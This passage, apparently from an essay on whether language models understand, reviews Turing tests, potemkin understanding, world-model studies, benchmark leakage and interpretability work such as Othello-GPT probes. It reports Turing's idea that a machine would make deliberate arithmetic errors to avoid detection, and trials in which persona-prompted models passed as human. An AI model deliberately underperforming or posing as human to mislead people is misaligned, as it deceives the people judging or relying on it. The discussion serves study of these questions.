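The remaining answer is that O can inherit what the word refers to from A and B, so he doesn't need any coconuts. Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he used the word as other English speakers do. Kim reports that in 2025 the philosopher Emma Borg argued similarly that language models' outputs are genuinely meaningful because they defer to an existing practice among people who use language meaningfully. On Dretske's account, information even passes from the coconut to A's eyes, to her message and to O, if every link is reliable.

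If this is right, O's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, so Bender and Koller are wrong to say that only A gives his messages meaning. But a speaker can inherit a word's reference without much understanding. Putnam could have truthfully told a friend that elms were dying in the park without being able to point one out. Borg herself tentatively suggests that it may make no sense to say that language models understand. Someone who holds that understanding is an ability would instead ask how much O can do with the word. If he could tell A how much rope her catapult needs and why it keeps throwing short, he would understand more about catapults than Putnam did about elms, even though he couldn't recognise a catapult on the beach.

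## Experiments that test understanding by outputs

Bender and Koller expected their octopus's lack of understanding to show once somebody needed practical help from him. Researchers can choose what to ask a real machine and see how it answers, but it is hard to find questions that a system without understanding would get wrong.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. Turing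 predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting this right after five minutes.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges for the imitation game, a player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, when the correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. A machine can therefore lose by being too good at arithmetic, even though the game is meant to test thinking. Turing accepts that a machine might also do badly because it thinks very differently from people. He considers this a strong objection, but says it wouldn't matter if a machine did well.

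The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means that the only way to be sure a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person. People who took this seriously would each believe that they alone could think. In practice, people avoid this argument by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

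This is a good reply to anyone who insists on experiencing the machine's thoughts directly, but it is less effective against someone who only wants to know how the machine produces its answers. A teacher who finds the answers written on a pupil's sleeve changes her mind about what he understands without needing to experience his thoughts.

Turing's more useful suggestion was to leave out the third player and hold an oral examination, as teachers do to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined a machine that had written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine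 replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the replies would be hard to prepare. The questions also test whether the machine can tell what would change if a word were different, which is much closer to understanding than passing for human is.

### Passing for human

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the best-known recent trials of Turing's game. In their 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes. Judges identified GPT-4 as human 54% of the time, the 1960s program ELIZA 22% of the time, and real people only 67% of the time.

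Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's three-party format. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once, then had to say which was the person. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, 126 students and 158 online participants took part. Some models received only a short instruction that they were in a Turing test. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In a later trial with 205 new participants, the conversations lasted 15 minutes.

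| System | Instructions | Minutes | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | Persona | 5 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | No persona | 5 | 38% |
| ELIZA | Baseline | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | Persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | Baseline | 15 | 17% |

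Whether a system passed depends on the standard. Turing forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without a persona, as judges identified the human 64% of the time. Only the models with a persona met the stricter standard that judges do no better than guessing.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, whereas guessing would have produced 50%. They must have noticed some difference between the machine and the person and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, since reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time.

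Judges mostly made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to choose the partner who made small spelling mistakes, didn't know something, or answered directly without sounding formal. As Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, though hardly anyone would say that ELIZA understands more. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, although an instruction to use slang presumably didn't improve its understanding of the topics discussed.

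A pass shows that the machine can keep up an ordinary conversation in character for five or fifteen minutes, which takes more than ELIZA's stock questions. It is only weak evidence that the machine understands any particular subject, because the judges seldom asked about one in depth. The result also depends on who is judging. The students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask one another about their campus.

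In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott describes two attitudes to tests of this kind. On the "duck test" view, a system that behaves as if it understands probably does understand. On the "axiomatic rejection" view, a system trained only on text can't understand, so any test it passes must be a bad test. Trott prefers the duck test, but worries about Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found in 1907 that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reacting to the questioner's small involuntary movements. Trott mentions a similar case in which the early language model BERT did well on a test because certain words gave away the answers. When researchers removed those clues, BERT did no better than chance.

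### Explaining a concept and applying it

Examiners conclude that a student understands a subject from an exam that covers only a few of the possible questions about it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains when this is justified. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts every relevant example into valid (1) or invalid (0), with f* as the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, fairly predictable ways. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that rules out all these misunderstandings, so anyone who answers every question in it correctly has f = f*.

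A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and some think that any 17 syllables in three lines will do. Then a student who accepts a 5-7-5 poem and rejects both a 5-8-5 poem and a 7-5-5 poem has understood the concept. But a machine could give the same three answers and still reject every haiku about rivers. No person would make that mistake, so no examiner would think of testing for it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages that were only façades. As with Moore's sealed machines, a finite test is conclusive only if the tester already knows the range of possibilities.

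"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measured how often models define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. Seven models each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were judged correct. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, it was also asked to classify examples, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The "potemkin rate", the share of wrong answers after a correct definition, was 0.40 for both writing and editing. For classification it was 0.55, but on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

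These are still large error rates for concepts the models had just defined. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said the word didn't rhyme.

Some of the errors may come from the questions. For psychological biases, the examples included 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided which biases the posts contained. A model that disagreed with the experts about a borderline post may still have understood the bias.

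People can also explain rules that they misapply. Many students can define iambic pentameter but write lines that don't scan. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly say that we may not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. They therefore added classification questions to the definition, and found that models that passed this longer test did only slightly better on further questions. They also considered whether people would fail the same tasks, and answered with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. A measured error rate for people who had given correct definitions would be stronger evidence. If such people got 25% of the editing tasks wrong, the models' 40% would look much less strange.

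Even if people did just as badly, the study would still show that a correct definition from these models is poor evidence that they can apply the concept. Anyone who wants to rely on a model needs to know that.

Another experiment avoids disputes about expert labels. Mancoridis and colleagues had a model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means it contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. All of the models tested are now well behind the best ones.

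In the last procedure, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. The potemkin rate was 0.62 on the same kind of scale, or disagreement in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But it is a lower bound on errors, which aren't always misunderstandings. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. Someone who understands cousins can make that mistake by losing count of the generations.

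Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, list other failures that would be surprising in a person. One model could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32 but not (7/5)x + 31. The two calculations are equally hard, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears all over the internet. Success on the first formula alone would have suggested that the model could do this kind of arithmetic, but changing two numbers revealed that it had relied on a familiar case.

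### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Ludwig and colleagues also ask whether such failures are random errors in an otherwise accurate picture of the world. One of their examples is a 2024 study in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for 12.6 million New York taxi rides. The network almost always proposed legal turns and could find routes between new pairs of places. Vafa's team then reconstructed the street map that its directions implied. The map contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets at impossible angles. When the researchers forced the network to take detours, it often failed to reach its destination.

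The paper concludes that a network can give good directions without a coherent map. People also find their way around cities with distorted mental maps, so a wrong map doesn't show that the network knew nothing about the streets. The detours are better evidence of what it knew, because a driver who knows how the streets connect can go around a closed road, while one who has only learned common sequences of turns may get lost.

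*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment, which tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits would learn Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would be but not explain why. Newton later derived the ellipses from his law, which also explains much else.

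They simulated ten million sequences of positions of planets and their suns, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

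F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system they gave the network 1% of the true forces, and its predictions of the rest were poor.

Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one of the masses. For a comparison system that was given the true masses, positions and velocities (the "oracle"), the search found Newton's law every time. They inferred that the network had no single law of gravitation and behaved as if it used different rules of thumb for different samples.

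The comparison with the oracle was not quite fair, because the network received only positions and no masses, but the missing masses explain at most part of its failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a physicist who saw only the paths couldn't calculate the force on a new planet either. But she would know that the force pulls the planet towards the sun and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Three of the network's five formulas don't include the distance. In our own solar system, she could also have worked out the rest of the forces from a few true ones.

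The network's setup seems to explain more. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the untrained network represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a transformer can learn the Newtonian model if its designers build in a few general assumptions, such as that nearby positions are similar and that what happens next depends mainly on the recent past. How much of the past orbit the network receives also affects which model it learns. The orbit study therefore shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but it doesn't show that such networks can't learn the law.

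Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, to test whether a network relies on the board when it learns a new task. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict moves in 20 million games scored 0.70 on this, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained transformer was worse at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Its training in predicting moves had not taught it to use the board when learning the new task.

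When other networks were trained to draw the board, their drawings were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had kept enough of the board to predict which moves were legal, which was all their original training had rewarded. But a network could keep track of the whole board and still fail to use it when learning arbitrary labels from a few examples. This method tests how a network learns, so it can miss information the network already has.

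Most of these studies come from one circle of researchers. Sendhil Mullainathan, for example, co-wrote the potemkin, taxi and orbit studies, as well as the paper with Ludwig. This overlap makes checks by other groups, such as *From Kepler to Newton*, more valuable, though it is no reason to doubt the studies' numbers.

### World models that language models write

Researchers can ask a language model to write down a world model, instead of inferring one from its predictions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games. Each had to list the players, the possible states and actions, how likely each action was to lead to each new state, and what every player could observe. The written world model is an output and need not match anything inside the language model, but a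 planning program could use it to choose actions.

With three attempts per game, the five models produced 135 written world models. Djaffal and colleagues first checked that each one ran and was consistent, for example that the probabilities of all possible results of an action added up to 1, and 134 passed. Then they compared the structure of each with a reference version they had written, ignoring the names of players, states and actions, much as Newman's definition of "same structure" does. Only 28 of the 134 matched the reference exactly.

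They also measured partial agreement. Coverage is the share of the reference structure that a written model reproduces, and precision is the share of the written model that the reference supports. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

A model that covers 80% of the reference with only 20% precision scores 0.32. The 134 models averaged 0.366, and their most common problem was that they contained too much.

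The validity check couldn't have caught this, because it never compared the written model with the game. Suppose the game involves a fair coin, but in the written model heads comes up 90% of the time. The model is consistent and will run without errors, but it describes a different game, and a planner that relies on it will bet on heads.

A failure to match is also hard to interpret. Someone can split one state into two without changing how a game plays, just as a box with four states can flash its lamp on the same presses as a box with two. The comparison still counts the split as a difference. It also covers only the first three moves, so it can miss differences that appear later. Djaffal and colleagues accept that a situation may have several reasonable descriptions. They noticed that agreement depended more on the game than on which language model described it, which suggests that some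 games leave more room for choice.

The ranking of the models supports this caution. Llama 3.3, released in 2024, had the most exact matches, nine out of 27, while the far more capable Claude Opus 5 had only one. Concluding from this that Llama understands games better seems strange. Claude tended to add detail, which was sometimes clearly wrong. In a game with two possible bids, it invented four, although the case excluded invented bids, and its version had 101 states. The researchers had also switched off the models' written reasoning, so the results don't show how well they would do if they could work through the game first.

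### One model, two scores

Changing the set-up can alter a result more than changing the model. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test with one set-up and 99.9% on the same test with another.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each score comes from a different harness, the code around the model. The lower score comes from a standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models and which the foundation uses to compare them. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage context, the material available to the model at each step.

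Chen and colleagues recommend specifying the system before asking what it understands, and here the score depends on that choice. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% under the conditions used to compare it with other models, and 99.9% with OpenAI's tools for handling a long history. The Next Web treated the tools as separate from the model in its headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). But a person who solves a long puzzle with a notebook still has to understand the puzzle. The tools may have helped mainly by keeping the results of earlier moves available. If so, the lower score partly reflects poor record-keeping.

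Experimenters also need to specify which ability they are testing for. OpenAI said that its model "saturates" the test, meaning it has almost no room left to improve on it. The foundation said it was not claiming the model had general intelligence. Both statements can be true, because a nearly perfect score shows that a model can work out unfamiliar small games, and people disagree about how much else it shows. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%, but anyone who concluded then that language models couldn't do this would have been proved wrong within six months.

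### Questions the model has already seen

Hidden test items matter because a model trained on the questions may only be reproducing memorized answers. A score shows how a model does on new material only if the test and the training data don't overlap, a requirement Ludwig and colleagues call "no training leakage". Overlap is often hard to check because companies rarely publish what they train on.

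Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. If it had memorised the answers to 40 of them, it got 40 of the other 60 right, or 67%. If it had memorised 70, it got only 10 of the other 30 right, or 33%. Someone who doesn't know how many answers the model had memorised can't tell which percentage reflects its ability.

SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main tests of programming ability, consists of 500 real faults in published software. A model has to repair each fault, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and said that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least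 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

Leakage makes successes less informative, because the model may have remembered the repair, while faulty tests make failures less informative, because the repair may have been correct. At least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, had tests that could reject a good repair, for example because it didn't use a name that the description never mentioned. When both faults affect a problem, a model that remembered the original repair could use the right name and pass, while a better programmer who had never seen it would fail. At the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memory rather than more skill.

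Ludwig and colleagues recommend testing models whose weights were fixed and published before the test material existed. Such a model can't have memorised a news report from the month after its release. The questions may still closely resemble older ones, though, since an arithmetic problem written after the release may differ from an old one only in its numbers.

### Matching the test to the rival explanation

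Each way of succeeding without understanding calls for a different test.

| Rival explanation of a success | Test that counts against it | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The system remembers the answers | Use questions written after its training ended | New questions that closely resemble old ones |
| It recognises a familiar type of question | Change a detail that changes the correct answer | Variations that are common in the training data |
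| It repeats an explanation it has learned | Have it recognise, produce and correct examples | Standard examples learned along with the explanation |
| It picks up clues from the questions or pleases the judges | Remove the clues and test a simple program such as ELIZA for comparison | Clues that nobody has noticed |
| It has a trick that works for one task | Set a new task that depends on the same facts, such as a detour | A separate trick for the new task |
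| The harness does part of the work | Run the same model with several harnesses | Help that all the harnesses provide |

An examiner can combine several of these tests in one conversation, as Turing did with the sonnet. Suppose she invents a machine with six gears in a row and asks a model which way the last one turns. She then removes the third gear, closes the gap and asks again. Finally, she asks the model to find the mistake in someone else's wrong answer. A stored answer would fail on the first question because the machine is new, and a memorised rule that the last gear turns the opposite way from the first would fail on the second, because the first and last of five gears turn the same way.

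A model can also fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Before concluding that a model doesn't understand gears, a researcher should give the same questions to people who do and see how often they make mistakes. She should also have someone else check her answer key, and make sure the model had all the information it needed. Vafa and colleagues could test whether missing information explains the failure in their orbit experiment by giving the network the planets' masses and seeing whether it then finds Newton's law.

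## Experiments that look inside the system

A language model that passes every test on gears may track which way each gear turns, or it may rely on a trick that the examiner hasn't thought of. Researchers who have the model's weights can look inside it to try to tell which. They can read every number it computes, which nobody can do with a brain, but there are billions of numbers and none is labelled.

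### Reading a fact off the inner states

When a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. These change with every input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. A probe predicts some fact about the input using only the activations from one layer. To build a probe that detects mentions of cats, a researcher runs the network on thousands of sentences, records the activations, labels each record "cat" or "no cat", and trains the probe on the labelled records. She then tests it on activations from new sentences.

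The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means "cat". Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe has learned w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activations (3, 1) score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe predicts "cat". The activations (1, 3) score 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it predicts "no cat". We can picture the activations as a point in space and w as a direction. The further the point lies along that direction, the higher the score.

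A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a probe could mislead researchers about a network trained on a board game. The network's activations might record only the moves so far. If the probe had learned the rules of the game during its own training, it could work out the state of the board from the moves, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the network keeps track of the board. This is less of a worry with linear probes, which can do little more than compute weighted sums of the activations.

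To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In one of Goldstein and Levinstein's examples, a model has received the words "I ate these", so "apples" is a more likely next word than "apple". Suppose a researcher has found a direction in the activations that seems to stand for the plural. If she pushes the activations the opposite way and "apple" becomes more likely, she has evidence that the model uses that direction. If nothing changes, the direction may carry information that the model doesn't use.

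Interventions can mislead too. A large change may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own, and its behaviour in that state is weak evidence of how it normally works. The most convincing results come from small changes that have exactly the effect the researcher predicted.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so working out the current board from a list of moves requires keeping track of these changes.

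In work first published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Beckmann and Queloz recount that Li's team left every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, out of the training. The network still predicted legal moves in those games, so it could not have been repeating games it had memorised.

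Li's team then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes made many mistakes, but slightly more complex probes had an error rate of 1.7%. The team then altered the activations so that a disc of one colour counted as the other. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the network could also handle boards that no series of legal moves can produce. No game in its training could have contained such a board, so this is good evidence that the network works out moves from an inner record of the board.

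Li compared the network to a crow that listens through a window as two people call out their moves in a board game, and starts calling out legal moves itself. Somebody then finds seeds on the crow's perch, arranged like the board. If somebody moves the seeds while the crow is away, and the crow returns and calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it is hard to deny that the crow relies on the seeds.

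Since the linear probes had failed, the board may have been in the network only in the sense that a jet stream is in a climate model. The model may contain no variable for the jet stream, yet a meteorologist can find one in its numbers, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. But in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked almost perfectly if they were used to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" means the colour of whoever moves next. This makes sense because the network has to predict moves for both players, and with "mine" and "yours" the same rule applies on every turn.

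*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) treats this episode as a warning that what researchers find depends on the concepts they look for. The warning is fair, but the network could have matched neither set of labels. It matched one closely, and when Nanda's team erased a disc from the inner board, the predicted moves again changed as expected.

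Beckmann and Queloz also reduced the directions for different squares to two dimensions to see how they are arranged. Neighbouring squares ended up next to each other and formed a recognisable grid. They are cautious about this result because they did not test whether the network uses the layout. Li's team had also found a fainter grid even when they applied the method to random mixtures of the moves, so the method itself may have produced part of the pattern.

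The network's training affects how much of the board it uses. Li's team trained one version on random legal games and another on games between experts, then measured how much each square affected the network's top-ranked next move. In the version trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered. In the version trained on expert games, distant squares mattered too, as they do to a good player.

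Nanda's team found that the network relied less on its inner board near the end of a game, possibly because simple shortcuts work well when few squares are left. Later researchers also found many local rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when somebody plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. So the network uses its inner board, but the board does not explain everything the network does. The board is also a record of a small, closed game in which nothing is hidden.

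### Above, below, left and right

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, a language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations.

Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but they could have done so even if the network had only retained the word "above" from the sentence.

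The geometry is more interesting. If the model's inner space resembled ordinary space, the direction for "below" would be the exact opposite of the direction for "above". Tehenan and colleagues measured how far each pair was from being opposite, with 0° for exact opposites and 90° for unrelated directions. They did this with all the activations and again after reducing them to the few dimensions along which they varied most. In one of the later layers, the angles were:

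| Pair | All activations | After the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

They also added the directions for "above" and "left" and compared the sum with the direction for "diagonally above and left". For four such combinations, the average difference was about 67° with all the activations and 6° after the reduction.

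The model contains a small space in which these relations are arranged much as they are in a room, but most of its activity in response to the sentences lies outside that space. Discarding dimensions can make a pattern look neater than it is, but it seems unlikely to pair "above" with "below" rather than with "left" unless the network had already related them that way.

Tehenan and colleagues also added the direction for a spatial relation to the activations and checked whether the answer moved towards that relation. They report that the model uses the inner space in its predictions. But they counted a success when the correct word appeared in the answer, and adding the direction could have made the word "left" more likely without changing where the model represented the object. A harder test would be to describe a book to the left of a cup and a cup to the left of a table, move the cup in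 the inner space, and see whether the model changes its answer about the book and the table.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use results like these to describe three kinds of understanding, and they link each kind to a mechanism researchers can look for. Each kind is a grasp of certain connections.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects the many ways one thing can appear. It requires a feature, which is a direction in the network's activations that stands for a single thing or property. A network has more features than neurons, so the features overlap and a single neuron takes part in many of them. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a few items in a very long list of candidate features. Researchers disagree about how reliably this finds the features that the original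 network uses.

With this method, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. The researchers then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

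Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature helps to produce the output rather than merely accompanying mentions of the bridge. That seems right, although such an extreme setting shows little about how the feature works in an ordinary conversation. They add that training selects features for what they contribute, which gives each feature a function. Claude's answer about its body can then count as a misapplied concept rather than just an odd output.

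The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, which connects things through facts. Some facts are fixed during training. For example, once the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, later weights can activate a feature for "in San Francisco". By interfering with different parts of the network, researchers have found that this recall happens mainly in the layers between the attention steps. Other facts change while the model is running. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of tracking these is Othello-GPT.

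The highest tier is principled understanding. A model has it when a compact circuit (a group of parts that together carry out one computation) produces a range of facts that the model would otherwise have to memorise. The clearest case comes from another study by Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained a small network on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13.

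The network first memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles:

1. Turn each number into a fraction of a full circle. 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 401.4°, which is the same position as 41.4°.
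3. Give each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between its position and this one. The answer 13 lies at 41.4°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

One circle isn't precise enough, because 12 and 14 each score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. On a circle where they go round 20 times as fast, 12 and 14 score only 0.44. On that circle 30 scores 0.998, but it scores only 0.59 on the first one. Only the right answer scores high on all five circles, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

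The researchers checked this by switching off only the circuit, then everything except the circuit, at various points in training. The circuit had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed those answers.

This rules out a lookup table, which no test of outputs could do. It is less clear that the network understands addition. A pocket calculator also applies a general method, and few people think it understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz can point out that engineers put the method into the calculator, while the network learned its own. That difference matters if understanding depends partly on how a system acquired its abilities. If understanding depends only on the mechanism, either the calculator understands addition too or understanding requires more than a circuit.

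Beckmann and Queloz distinguish such "crystallized" understanding, which is set during training, from the "fluid" ability to find a new principle on the spot. They thought language models were much weaker at the second. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest this has changed.

### Many mechanisms at once

Large models rarely work as neatly as the network that adds on circles. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and a third that it ended in 95. The model combined these results to get 95. When the same model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" made every sport more likely, while the name made basketball more likely and the other sports less likely.

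The mechanisms also vary in quality. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. A model readily accepts that all apples are fruits when given the premises "All apples are edible fruits" and "All edible fruits are fruits". It is less likely to accept an equally valid argument whose premises include "All vegetations are institutions".

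In 2025, Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only for particular ones. Removing the input-specific weights made a model worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but did much less damage to logical reasoning and to answering questions about a text provided in the prompt. This supports the idea that a single model contains both memorised material and general methods.

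Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. So "Does the model understand logic?" may have no single answer. A model can have a circuit for valid arguments while other circuits determine its answer to a particular question. People also reject valid arguments with silly premises, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding a misleading shortcut, and at looking for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that a model's good score deserves less trust than a person's, because it may come from many separate shortcuts.

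### When a match is about the world

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a network's inner states can mirror the positions of the world's cities without representing those cities. He cites Newman, who showed that any collection with enough members has any given structure under some relation. A network contains so many states and relations that a long enough search will find a match for almost anything.

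Williams adds two conditions. The first is that later processing in the network must respond to the inner relation. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might happen to match the order of some events outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The second is that the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its task. The distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

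These conditions mostly answer Newman's objection that Russell had no basis for preferring one relation to another. For Williams, the relevant inner relation is determined by the network's processing, and the relevant outer relation by its task.

There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Merullo and colleagues found that a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to its activations. When they added the same list while the model was processing China or Somalia, the model's output tended to move towards "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this addition can't be the whole mechanism.

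The second condition is harder to test because patterns in text also mirror the world. People often mention Paris when they write about France, so a model's states might match the map only because the model tracks which words appear together. Williams suggests looking for cases where word patterns differ from the facts. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. Researchers could shift a model's inner states towards the true pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the most common pairs of words, and see which change helps more.

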